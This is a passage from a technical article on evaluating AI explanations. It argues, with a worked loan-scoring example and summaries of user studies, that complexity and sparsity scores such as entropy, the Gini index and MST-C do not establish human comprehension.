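The two versions make the same decisions as long as the single rule implies that everybody else is accepted. The three-rule version has five conditions in total, compared with two in the single rule, but its average rule length is lower, at 1.67 conditions instead of 2. DFKI's catalogue includes works that use the average, the sum and the maximum, so an evaluator could rank either version as simpler.

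Depth and size can conflict in the same way. A tree with a chain of four questions and an exit after each has a depth of 4 and five leaves. A tree with three questions on every path has a depth of 3 but eight leaves. The second tree is simpler for an applicant who follows one path, but more complex for an auditor who has to check every path. For this reason, some works in the catalogue count only the conditions in the rule that applies to a single case.

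Even counting conditions takes some judgement. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez trained a decision tree to identify which of twelve copyists wrote a passage of a twelfth-century Bible, using ten measurements of the writing. They limited its depth to five to keep the rules easy to compare. Two rules lead to the copyist labelled 7. One has five conditions, and the other has four, or five if requiring a measurement to lie between 0.05 and 0.73 counts as two conditions. LIME explains the same kind of decision by ranking all ten measurements, and there is no common unit for comparing ten weighted measurements with four or five conditions.

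### What the attribution scores leave out

Every sparsity measure that Hurley and Rickard compare depends only on the magnitudes of the numbers, not on their order. They treat these two properties as assumptions too basic to include among their six tests. Entropy and the feature counts also have both properties.

Because the calculation ignores signs, a letter that reports debt as +5 and income as −1 has the same complexity as the correct one, although the applicant would read that borrowing helped and earning hurt. The calculation also ignores which feature has which number, so swapping debt and years employed made no difference earlier. Bhatt and colleagues give a small example that involves both signs and order. One explanation gives two features the values −1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. The nonzero values belong to different features and have opposite signs, but each explanation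 has an entropy of zero. Averaging them gives −0.5 and 0.5, which has the highest entropy possible for two features.

Effective complexity also ignores signs, but it depends on which feature has which number, because the ranking determines which features are held fixed in the model. If the numbers for debt and years employed are swapped, the original applicant's score rises from 2 to at least 3, because fixing years employed and late payments is not enough to guarantee the refusal. Effective complexity is therefore partly a test of faithfulness, and it falls outside the definition of complexity as something calculated from the explanation alone.

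The scores also count every feature as one unit, however detailed it is. An income of $40,127 and an income range of $35,000–$45,000 each count as one. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez account for detail separately with *mutual information*, which measures how much the features shown to the reader reveal about the original data. In the copyist example, replacing exact measurements with ranges reduced mutual information from 8.80 to 0.92, while the number of features stayed at ten.

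They also tried a deliberately bad alternative that overwrote randomly chosen measurements with a meaningless value. This lowered the mutual information to 3.70, so the alternative scored as simpler than the original. In the passage they examined, however, it had overwritten an important measurement, and LIME then often got the direction of the evidence wrong. A second check, which measures how much information the features carry about the model's prediction, did not detect this because it averages over all the passages and this one was an exception.

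Entropy, the Gini index and the pixel count do not depend on where pixels are in an image. Shuffling the pixels of a heat map, which colours each pixel by its attribution, scatters a bright patch on a bird's head across the picture but leaves all three measures unchanged.

### Adding the arrangement of pixels

*Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality* (Mesgari, Ma and colleagues, March 2026) introduces Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness (MST-C), a score that depends on position. Such measures are still unusual, and the VXAI review's group for the cohesion of an explanation has only two references.

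The calculation starts by dropping the signs and keeping the fifth of the pixels with the highest attributions. It then finds the shortest network of straight lines that joins all of these pixels, known as a minimum spanning tree, and the tightest outline around them, like a rubber band stretched round a set of pins. The score is

$$\text{MST-C} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{A_{\text{hull}}}} \times \frac{|V|}{L_T}$$

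where $A_{\text{hull}}$ is the area inside the outline, $|V|$ is the number of pixels kept and $L_T$ is the total length of the network. A higher score means a more compact explanation. Mesgari and colleagues also multiply the score by the length of the image's diagonal, to give more convenient numbers.

An example with four pixels shows how the score works, leaving out the diagonal. If the pixels form a square with sides of one pixel, the area is 1 and three lines of length 1 join them, so the score is 4/3, or 1.33. If they sit at the corners of a square with sides of ten pixels, the area is 100 and the network has a length of 30, which gives a score of 0.013. Two pairs of neighbours, ten pixels apart, score 0.105. Entropy and the Gini index cannot distinguish these patterns if the attributions are the same.

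Mesgari and colleagues calculated MST-C for 250 photographs, using three image models and six attribution methods. GradCAM, which produces smooth blobs, had by far the highest averages, at 265 for one model and 198 for another. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which produce fine speckles, averaged between 116 and 122 on all three models. Three variants of a method called layer-wise relevance propagation ranged from 119 to 145. (These published averages seem to include a further factor of about 100 that is missing from the formula, but it doesn't affect the ranking.)

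GradCAM's lead is largely due to its low resolution. It typically calculates attributions on a 7 by 7 grid and enlarges the result to the size of the image, so neighbouring pixels have similar values. Mesgari and colleagues also made another method's heat maps progressively coarser. MST-C peaked at 308 when they had smoothed ten of the model's layers, but they thought the maps looked best with around one layer smoothed. They acknowledge that blobs score better, including blurry ones that may be hard to understand.

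MST-C is mostly consistent with the older scores. Across the 250 images, it correlated positively with the Gini index, by as much as 0.85 for one combination of method and model, and negatively with entropy and effective complexity. These signs are expected, because high values of MST-C and the Gini index indicate simplicity, while high values of entropy and effective complexity indicate complexity.

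The scores can still disagree on individual heat maps. One pair had Gini indices of 0.83 and 0.88 but MST-C scores of 148 and 122, so the sparser map was less compact. Another pair had MST-C scores of 161 and 125 but effective complexities of 50,172 and 50,176. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains exactly 50,176 pixels, so effective complexity was at or near its maximum for both maps and could hardly have separated them. Mesgari and colleagues calculated the older scores with Quantus, a software library whose implementations may differ in some details from the original definitions.

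MST-C always keeps a fixed share of the pixels and weights them equally, so it discards the differences in weight that entropy and the Gini index measure. It also doesn't measure whether the highlighted pixels are the right ones, and it did not correlate consistently with one test of faithfulness or one test of whether the heat map highlights the correct part of the image.

Mesgari and colleagues did not test MST-C on readers, and they leave a user study to future work. They claim in their abstract that it expresses "which heatmaps are perceived as legible by humans", but they base this on earlier research, other scores and their own inspection of example images. They also describe legibility as a precursor to understanding rather than the same thing. In 2020, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez made more modest claims for their own metrics, offering them as a way to choose a few explanations to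 show participants in a user study, which would still be needed.

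## How comprehension is tested

Researchers test comprehension by giving people an explanation and asking them questions with right and wrong answers. The researchers can mark the answers against what the explanation implies or against what the model does, and the two don't always agree. For example, someone who predicts that the $60,000 earner will be refused has read the bank's rule correctly but is wrong about the model.

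Most tests score people's answers against the model's behaviour. They therefore measure understanding of the model, which depends on how faithful the explanation is to the model as well as on the reader. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) note in *Explanation Navigator* that such tests do not directly show whether people have understood the explanation itself.

### Predicting and checking an output

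In *forward simulation*, a person predicts the model's output for a given input. For example, they might be asked, "An applicant earns $32,000, owes $22,000, has worked for four years and has paid late twice. What will the model decide?" The score is 4 − 1 − 4 + 0 − 1 = −2, so the correct answer is a refusal. Answering correctly suggests that the person can anticipate the model, at least for applicants like this one. But a random guess would be right half the time, and anyone who knows a little about lending would expect a bank to turn this applicant down.

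The explanation may also reveal the output that the participant is asked to predict. In the version of the test that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, the participant sees the input together with its explanation, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still defines forward simulation that way. A participant who has this applicant's four attributions and the average score of 4 only needs to add them up. Hase and Bansal object in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) that many explanations make the task trivial. LIME, for instance, gives a predicted probability. They had participants study explanations of some cases and then predict the output for others.

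In *verification*, the person checks a proposed output: "The software proposes to accept this applicant. Does that follow from the rule?" The correct answer is no, because the applicant has debt above $20,000 and two late payments. Answering correctly shows that the person can apply the rule and notice a conflict, but they can do this by matching the two conditions one at a time, without realising that a high enough income can outweigh both. Someone who trusts the software and always answers "yes" will also do well, unless about half the proposals are wrong.

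Asking people whether an output follows from the explanation is different from asking whether the output is a good decision, which they may be able to judge from what they already know. For example, participants in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) judged whether a language model had solved problems correctly, and those who knew a problem well could do so without any explanation.

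### Changing the input

In *counterfactual simulation*, the person knows the model's output for one input and predicts how it would change if the input were different. The bank could ask: "The model refused the original applicant, who had paid late three times. Would it have accepted them if they had never paid late?" The correct answer is yes, because the score would rise by three points to exactly zero.

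This question is harder than it looks for a reader with the feature attribution. The −2 for late payments is relative to the average applicant, who has one late payment, so having none would raise the score by three points. Adding back only two points gives −1 and wrongly predicts a refusal. A reader who works this out has understood more than the order of the numbers, although a guess would still be right half the time.

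The same question can be easy or impossible depending on the explanation. The counterfactual letter states that the model would have accepted the applicant with $16,000 of debt, so a question about that amount tests only whether people can find the figure. They can't answer a question about late payments, because the letter doesn't mention them. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally suggested asking people to find a change that would alter the output, which is harder to guess. Hase and Bansal instead gave people ready-made changes, which is easier to do on a large scale.

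One film review used in testing shows why a wrong answer isn't always the reader's fault. A model had classed the review as positive, and a method called Anchor identified the word "bittersweet" as sufficient for that result. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the explanation no longer applied, and even a perfect reader could not tell from it whether the output would change. The output did change, and across all the methods tested, only 7 of the 13 answers given after readers saw an explanation were correct.

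Scores on counterfactual questions depend on which changes to the input the researchers choose. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) varies this choice by using different sets of counterfactual questions, with both human participants and language models as judges.

### Ranking features and recognising gaps

A ranking question might ask the applicant to order the four features from most harmful to most helpful. The correct order is debt, late payments, years employed and income, and a random guess has a 1 in 24 chance of matching it. A correct ranking shows that the applicant can tell which features mattered more in this decision. But they can copy the order from the numbers without knowing what a contribution of −5 means, or that Carla's order would be different. Many people would also put debt first without reading the letter. A careful reader of the faulty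 letter, which swaps debt and years employed, gets the model's ranking wrong.

Small, Xuan and colleagues (2023) suggest a simpler test in *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing*. The participant reads a statement such as "Income was the strongest factor in this specific loan application" and chooses between "true", "false", "can't say" and "don't know". "Can't say" means that the explanation doesn't settle whether the statement is true, while "don't know" means that the participant is unsure.

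With "can't say" as an answer option, researchers can ask about what an explanation leaves out. Suppose the applicant has only the counterfactual letter, and the bank asks whether debt counted more against them than late payments. The right answer is "can't say", because the letter shows that less debt would have been enough, but a clean payment record would have been enough too. An applicant who answers "debt" is right about the model but has drawn a conclusion the letter doesn't support. A correct answer is evidence that the reader knows the explanation's limits, although a cautious person who always chooses "can't say" would also get it right. Researchers can catch this by mixing in questions that the explanation does answer.

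In an online study, Xuan and colleagues asked 316 people both kinds of question about a model that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. They had earlier interviewed nine people, who often filled gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions.

### What people would have got right anyway

Researchers can't tell from a test score whether an explanation helped unless they know how well people do without it. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, 32 undergraduates predicted how models would classify film reviews and census records. Before seeing any explanations, they were right about 63% of the time for the reviews and 71% for the records. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by about 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9. None of the other four methods clearly improved accuracy on either type of data when the researchers combined the forward and counterfactual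 tests.

*Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) used a similar forward test with 10 reviews. The researchers repeatedly warned participants to predict the model's output rather than use their own criteria, but their accuracy was already quite high before they saw the explanations.

Prior knowledge helps people predict a model's output most when the model is usually right, because they can work out the correct answer themselves. Hase and Bansal therefore made sure that the model was wrong in half of the forward test cases. In a loan study, half of the cases would be ones the model decided wrongly, such as refusals of people who would have repaid. Someone who predicted every case from a perfect knowledge of lending would then score only 50%.

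Small and colleagues consider removing the influence of prior knowledge by using an invented setting, such as one where participants choose a treatment for a sick extraterrestrial. People can't use medical expertise there, but they may not take the task seriously. The researchers therefore lean towards realistic settings, and they also suggest replacing familiar terms with made-up ones.

Hase and Bansal tested the same people before and after the explanations and attributed any improvement to the explanations. However, nobody in their study answered both rounds without explanations. The second round repeated the same questions, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

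Adding a separate group that receives no explanations solves this problem. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) divided 189 people into three groups of 63 and asked them to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to claim their Social Security pensions. During practice, one group received no explanations. Another received useful ones, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. The third received "placebic" explanations, which sounded like reasons but added nothing, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run.

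In the test that followed, the average error was 2.5 years with useful explanations, 2.9 with none and 3.1 with placebic ones. The useful explanations were clearly better than the placebic ones, but their advantage over no explanation was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). That advantage was significant when measured by participants' accuracy bonuses (p = 0.036), which treated all errors of four years or more alike. The evidence that the useful explanations helped is therefore weaker than the comparison with placebic explanations alone suggests.

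### With the explanation on screen or removed

If the letter stays on the screen, a test measures whether people can find and use what it contains, and they may succeed just by looking up a number. If the researchers remove the letter first, people also have to remember what they learned, so someone who understood it may still fail because they forgot it.

Hase and Bansal tested participants both with and without the explanations in view. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples but could not look back at them while predicting, and some complained that it was hard to remember what they had learned. In the counterfactual test, the explanations stayed in view. One method explained each output by showing a similar example that the model had learned. It raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test but not in the forward test, where accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant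 2.6 points. Hase and Bansal suggest that these explanations may help only when they appear beside the input. But the two tests also used different kinds of question, so memory may not be the reason.

Whether to leave the explanation on the screen during the test depends on how people will use it. A refused applicant can keep the letter, so it makes sense to leave it on the screen. A loan officer who studies some explained decisions and then has to notice the model's mistakes on new files needs to remember what they learned. Shymanski and colleagues removed the explanations and a box of definitions before their test because they wanted to know what people had learned from practice.

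### Measuring effort

Response time is easy to record as a measure of workload, but it is hard to interpret because a slow reader may be confused or careful, and a fast reader may have understood immediately or given up.

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, then their own performance, effort and frustration. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, and a high performance score means they think they did badly. In the original version, people also choose which scale in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to the workload. The number of times they choose a scale becomes its weight. Many researchers skip this step and take a simple average.

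Suppose an applicant rates the scales, in the order above, at 70, 5, 40, 30, 60 and 35. The simple average is 40. If their choices give the scales weights of 5, 0, 3, 2, 4 and 1, the weighted average is about 54. The simple average counts physical demand as much as mental demand, even though reading a letter takes almost no physical effort. The index also partly measures how successful people feel, because they rate their own performance.

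A low workload isn't always a sign of good comprehension. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) describes a study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which university students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less. Deslauriers and colleagues thought the students had mistaken the extra effort for poor learning. A bank that chose whichever letter felt easiest to read might likewise mistake effort for poor comprehension.

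### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether an explanation is clear takes less effort than testing them on it. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) distinguish three things that can be confused when researchers only ask. *Explanation goodness* is the quality of the explanation itself, which researchers who did not build the system judge using a checklist of properties such as clarity and precision. *Explanation satisfaction* is how far users feel that they understand the system after working with it. The user's *mental model* is their actual understanding, which researchers have to assess by setting tasks.

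A reviewer might find the bank's faulty letter clear and precise, and the applicant might be entirely satisfied with it. The applicant's false belief would come out only if somebody asked them whether three more years in the job would be enough.

Hoffman and colleagues hypothesise that good and satisfying explanations lead to better mental models, which in turn lead to better performance. They don't assume that the measures will agree, and they recommend using more than one task to study mental models. In one study they cite, people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour better. In another, people controlled a simulated factory process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. For prediction tasks, Hoffman and colleagues advise asking people how confident they are and why they chose their answers, to help identify lucky guesses.

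Small and colleagues propose a similar division into *comprehension*, *confidence* and *contentment*. They define comprehension by the gap between the information an explanation offers and what the reader takes from it, and include knowing what the explanation leaves out. Confidence is how sure readers are of their own understanding, and contentment is how reliable and informative they find the explanation. Comprehension here concerns the explanation, whereas Hoffman and colleagues' mental model concerns the AI system. Asking for confidence after each answer also distinguishes an applicant who is wrong but unsure from one who is wrong and about to act on the mistake. Their position paper proposes user studies but reports no results.

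Later experiments give more reason to keep these measures separate. In Shymanski and colleagues' study, people were equally satisfied with the software agent whether its explanations were useful or placebic. People who made smaller errors reported that the practice had prepared them better, but they answered the survey after seeing their test results, so they may just have been reporting how well they had done. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that people predicted better when they rated an explanation more highly, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest link.

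Schuff and colleagues' results are more favourable to self-report. People who rated a system as more predictable on their six questions tended to predict its outputs more accurately. But in their study of 200 people, adding explanations changed how predictable the system seemed without changing how accurately people predicted it. Ratings can therefore give some indication of who understands a system and still be a poor way to decide whether an explanation helped.

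Researchers still use self-reports as a main outcome. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding a language model's written explanation to the charts increased people's "perceived understanding" of an AI's decisions, as well as their perceived trust.

### An experiment on overconfidence

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and they have found it with bicycles, tides and many other subjects. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it also occurs with explanations of AI.

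Participants imagined lending money through an online platform. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's prediction of the risk that each borrower would default. The table coloured each of the model's seven features red or blue to show whether, according to SHAP, it raised or lowered the predicted risk. Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one.

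At several points, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant that they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant that they also understood the effects of particular values and possible interactions between features. The averages were:

| When participants rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
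| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The ratings fell in both groups when participants saw their test results, and in the moderated group also when participants had to write down how the model works. Taking the test did not significantly lower the ratings in either group. Between the first rating with explanations and the last, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group lowered their rating by at least one point.

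The test had eight questions. In six, participants estimated the predicted risk of a new borrower by choosing one of five ranges. In the other two, they chose which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. The moderated group also spent longer exploring the explanations (9.8 minutes, compared with 3.8), and its predictions were closer to the model's on average. The extra time may not be the cause of this slightly better understanding, because the researchers also recruited the two groups differently.

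The participants clearly overestimated how well they could predict the model, but it is less clear that the explanations were responsible. Chromik and colleagues tested only people who had seen explanations, so they could compare the scores only with guessing. The online group had also rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanations, already higher than the 3.64 they gave after seeing their results.

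## Why a low complexity score does not establish comprehension

A complexity score involves no participants, which makes it cheap but also stops it from settling whether anyone understood.

### A formula with no reader in it

Bhatt and colleagues make the omission easy to see, because they write each of their criteria as a function of the same three things:

$$\mu(f, g; x)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is the explanation method and $x$ is the input, such as one loan application. The explanation is $e = g(f, x)$, and the entropy score depends only on $e$. Comprehension also depends on the reader $r$ and the task $t$. We can write it as $C(e, r, t)$, the share of the task's questions that the reader answers correctly from the explanation.

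Suppose somebody claims that a score $S(e)$ equals comprehension. The two applicants who received the same four numbers, one of whom misread "late payments: −2", are enough to refute this. Ask both of them whether the −2 is a number of payments. One gets the question right and the other gets it wrong, so the claim requires

$$S(e) = C(e, r_1, t) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad S(e) = C(e, r_2, t) = 0$$

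and one number can't be both. Nothing here depends on entropy. The argument applies to any formula that takes only the model, the method and the input, including formulas that nobody has invented yet.

The same problem arises when one reader answers different questions. An applicant may correctly name debt as the feature that counted most, then wrongly predict that a clean payment record would have made no difference. The applicant scores 1 for comprehension on the first question and 0 on the second, although the letter's entropy is 1.15 in both cases.

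This argument leaves open the possibility that a score could predict average comprehension for one group of readers and one task. Fixing the task $t$ and averaging over the readers $r$ in the group leaves a number that depends only on the explanation. If 80% of refused applicants answer a question correctly from one letter and 60% from another, a score could in principle reproduce those averages. The same score would be wrong for loan officers if 95% of them answered correctly from either letter. Experiments are needed to find out whether any score works well even for one group and one task.

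### An unexplained code and a random culprit

A fourth applicant, Dina, earns $16,000, owes $7,000, has worked for two years and has paid late three times. Her score is 4 − 5 + 1 − 1 − 2 = −3, so the bank refuses her application. Her letter lists income −5, late payments −2, years employed −1 and debt +1. Suppose the bank then switches to a model that uses a code from its own records instead of income. Her new letter is the same except that it lists SEG_4 −5 in place of income −5, and the bank doesn't explain the code.

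Both letters have an entropy of 1.15 and a Gini index of 0.36, because the formulas don't use the labels. Each letter also gets the highest possible score, 1, for faithfulness to its own model. Bhatt and colleagues measure faithfulness by resetting some features to a baseline and correlating the change in the output with the sum of those features' attributions. In additive models like these, the two quantities are always equal when the baseline is the average applicant.

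Dina learns from the first letter that her low income counted most against her. From the second, she learns only that SEG_4 did, and she can't tell whether that code stands for her occupation, her neighbourhood or the branch where she applied. If a researcher asks her to rank the features, she can copy the order from either letter and get full marks. If the researcher asks which of her circumstances counted most, she can answer only from the first letter, though a loan officer who knows the bank's codes could answer from both. The letters have the same entropy but Dina understands them differently, so her comprehension can't be calculated from entropy alone.

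The other example uses the original applicant, whose score of −3 is seven points below the average applicant's. Suppose faulty software picks one feature at random and attributes all seven points to it. It picks years employed, so the letter lists years employed −7 and zero for everything else. This letter has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible, and is very easy to comprehend. The applicant correctly reports that, according to the letter, a short employment record was the whole reason for the refusal. They also wrongly conclude that four years in the job, the average, would have been enough, when the model would have given them −2 and still refused them.

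The coded letter impairs comprehension, while the random letter, like the one with swapped entries, impairs only the applicant's understanding of the model. Bhatt and colleagues require faithfulness as well as low complexity, which counts against the random letter. If we reset one feature at a time, their faithfulness measure gives the random letter −0.2 and the coded letter a perfect 1. An explanation can therefore pass on both complexity and faithfulness even if its reader doesn't understand it.

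### What the proxy has going for it

The bank's rule can be drawn as a tree with five nodes: two questions and three endpoints. We don't need an experiment to know that a tree with 5,000 nodes is harder to take in. If the larger tree is well balanced, an applicant following one path answers only about twelve questions, while an auditor has about 2,500 endpoints to check. The larger tree is still harder for both of them, and the node count correctly reflects this.

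Researchers seldom need a score for such an easy choice. They use scores to compare explanation methods whose outputs are much closer in complexity, such as Ben's letter, with the equivalent of 2.6 equally weighted features, and Carla's, with 3. People would struggle with 5,000 nodes, but that is no evidence that they would understand Ben's letter better than Carla's.

Cost is a better argument for using complexity scores. Mesgari and colleagues say they built proxies because consulting human experts is expensive, and a formula can rate thousands of heat maps overnight. Studies with lay people can be inexpensive, however. One research team put the cost of testing an explanation method in one scenario at about $50, and another paid 200 people £3 each. Doctors and loan officers charge more, so a researcher with fifty candidate methods can reasonably use a score to decide which five to test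 on people.

A proxy only has to correlate with comprehension, not equal it. The formal argument doesn't rule this out, but the correlation has to be measured. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) calls complexity "a common proxy for understandability" because less complex explanations are generally easier to understand, and *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) describes complexity metrics as evaluating "simplicity and comprehensibility". Mesgari and colleagues are more careful about MST-C, treating legibility only as a precursor of understandability.

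The choice of complexity metric also matters. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that interpret documents, compared how three complexity metrics ranked the same explanations. The correlations between them were only about 0.54 to 0.66. Even if one metric tracked comprehension closely, researchers would still need to test the other two separately.

A correlation between low complexity scores and comprehension might hold for explanations from existing methods but weaken once researchers optimise for a low score, as Bhatt and colleagues do with their procedure for lowering entropy. Concentrating the weight on one feature lowers entropy, whether or not it helps anyone understand the explanation.

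### Complexity against usefulness

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) compared automatic scores for heat maps, including a score for complexity, with how much the heat maps helped people. Of the 1,150 people who took part online, the three main experiments include 723 who passed the screening.

Participants studied five images, each shown with the model's classification and, in most groups, a heat map. They then predicted how the model would classify seven new images, shown without heat maps. They went through this cycle three times. To measure usefulness, Colin and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by that of a group that never saw heat maps, so a score of 1 means the heat maps made no difference.

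In the first experiment, the model told huskies from wolves using the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that lay people can't separate by shape. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the usefulness of each type of heat map, with an asterisk where it was significantly better than no heat map. One control group saw maps of what naturally stands out in an image, calculated without the model.

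| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control (ignores the model) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Colin and colleagues measured each heat map's complexity by its size as a compressed JPEG file. This approximates *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that could reproduce the picture, which no computer can calculate exactly. For the huskies and wolves, complexity was strongly related to usefulness, and the least complex method was the most useful. For the leaves, the result was inconclusive. For the foxes, no method helped, even though the heat maps weren't noticeably more complex than in the other experiments.

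The paper is not quite consistent about how well complexity predicts when heat maps fail. It lists among its contributions that complexity appears to be a better predictor than faithfulness, but in its discussion it calls the correlation with complexity weak, and too low to explain the failures. The discussion seems closer to the evidence, because six methods give only six points per experiment and the methods differ in much more than file size. GradCAM, whose smooth blobs also had the best MST-C scores, was the most useful method for the huskies and nominally the least useful for the foxes. A blob may be enough for someone to notice snow but too coarse to pick out the veins of a leaf.

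Faithfulness predicted usefulness no better. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness by how quickly the model's classification score fell as they removed the pixels that the heat map marked as most important, and found that it had a weak and possibly negative relationship with usefulness. They also concluded from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. This result parallels the random letter example, but the evidence for it is thin, because the drops to 0.95 and 0.94 are small and the control maps for the leaves scored slightly above 1.

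Colin and colleagues found that a different measure, an estimate of how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes, predicted usefulness much better. Heat maps helped less when the regions looked more alike. A map that highlights a fox's ears shows which region the model relies on, but not whether its decision depended on the ears being pointed or broad, and simplifying the map doesn't add that information.

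### Sparsity in a fraud office

Colin and colleagues compared heat maps that looked very different, whereas *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) kept the display the same and changed only the numbers in it. Its 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases with a model's risk score and, usually, a bar chart of attributions and written reasons.

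The attributions came from eight versions of the Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP estimates. They differ in what they substitute for a missing feature. For example, the loan letters compare each applicant with the average applicant. Another version might use someone with zero income, zero debt and so on as the comparison, which would change all the numbers.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured sparsity by dividing the sum of the attributions' absolute values by the square root of the sum of their squares. A lower score means a sparser explanation, so Ben's letter, at 1.39, is sparser than Carla's, at 1.73. Sparser explanations were associated with less confidence in the decision, after controlling for case difficulty and analyst experience. None of the automatic scores they tested, including those for faithfulness, was associated with greater clarity or confidence.

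The sparsest version overall compares a case only with past cases for which the model gave particular outputs. The odds that analysts judged it "clear" rather than "confusing" were about a third below average. Sparsity may not be the reason, because this version was also the least stable when the inputs changed slightly.

These results count against sparsity as a predictor of how people feel about an explanation. They don't directly test comprehension, since the analysts rated clarity by choosing between two labels and confidence by choosing among three. An explanation that lowered the analysts' confidence may even have helped them, since none of the eight versions reliably made them more accurate.

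### What it would take to validate a score

To show that a complexity score predicts comprehension, researchers would have to vary complexity while keeping faithfulness and format the same, then test readers' comprehension. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a good model in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, which reports an experiment on faithfulness. They point out that earlier comparisons of explanation methods did not separate faithfulness from sparsity, complexity and visual appearance. They suggest that complexity might explain why, on some of Colin and colleagues' images, people understood the model less well from more faithful heat maps.

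Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing both the data and the AI. They drew wandering lines, each with a bump or a dip hidden at a random position, and the simulated AI classified each line by which of the two it contained. A fully faithful heat map marked the relevant stretch of the line. In the less faithful versions, they shifted the heat map sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch. Its colours and smoothness stayed the same, and participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge because the lines didn't represent anything.

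Two hundred people each saw one version. They practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's classification of 20 more:

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. People were clearly less accurate with the 70% and 55% maps than with the 100% maps, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Between 70% and 55%, Baer and colleagues ruled out a drop of ten points or more, the smallest drop they had decided in advance would matter. A faithfulness score would rank the 70% maps well above the 55% maps, although both were almost useless to people. A complexity score could likewise improve over some ranges without benefiting users.

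The experiment also shows the risk of relying on one comprehension question. Of the 51 people given fully faithful heat maps, only 14 correctly described the pattern the AI used, while 31 described a wrong one. Some participants predicted the AI's decisions well but named the wrong pattern.

Complexity is harder to isolate than faithfulness, because cutting lines from a letter also removes information. The bank could avoid this by inventing several additive models with four inputs each. In some, one feature would usually have most of the weight, as in Ben's letter, with an entropy of 0.94. In others, the features would have equal weights and an entropy of 1.39. Every letter would be exact and have four lines in the same layout. But a model that depends mostly on debt is easier to predict even without a letter, so each model would need a comparison group that saw no letters. The researchers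 would then measure how much the letters improved people's answers.

Suppose the improvement is ten percentage points smaller with equal weights. This would show that entropy matters for those letters, questions and participants. To call entropy a proxy for comprehension in general, the researchers would have to write down what the result implies for untested cases, then test them. They might switch from LIME to another attribution method, from forward to counterfactual questions, and from online volunteers to loan officers. If the prediction failed for loan officers, entropy might still be a useful proxy for the volunteers.

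### An algorithm in the reader's place

Instead of scoring the explanation, researchers can have an algorithm take the comprehension test. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) call this approach SimEvals in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They train a machine learning model, the *agent*, on the information that participants in a user study would see, along with the correct answers, then test it on new questions. If researchers were evaluating the bank's letters for forward simulation, for instance, the agent would learn from many applications, letters and decisions, then predict decisions on new applications.

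If the agent does badly, the explanation probably lacks the information needed to answer, and people would have little chance either. Good performance by the agent shows that the explanation contains the information, but people may not be able to use it.

Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. For forward simulation, they used Hase and Bansal's results. For the other two tasks, they recruited 20 people per explanation type. One was to answer a counterfactual question about whether a piece of furniture would cost more if it were longer, and the other was to detect whether somebody had corrupted a model's training data by filling in missing ages with the average. In the table below, GAM is a generalized additive model, whose feature contributions people can read directly.

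| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual question | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
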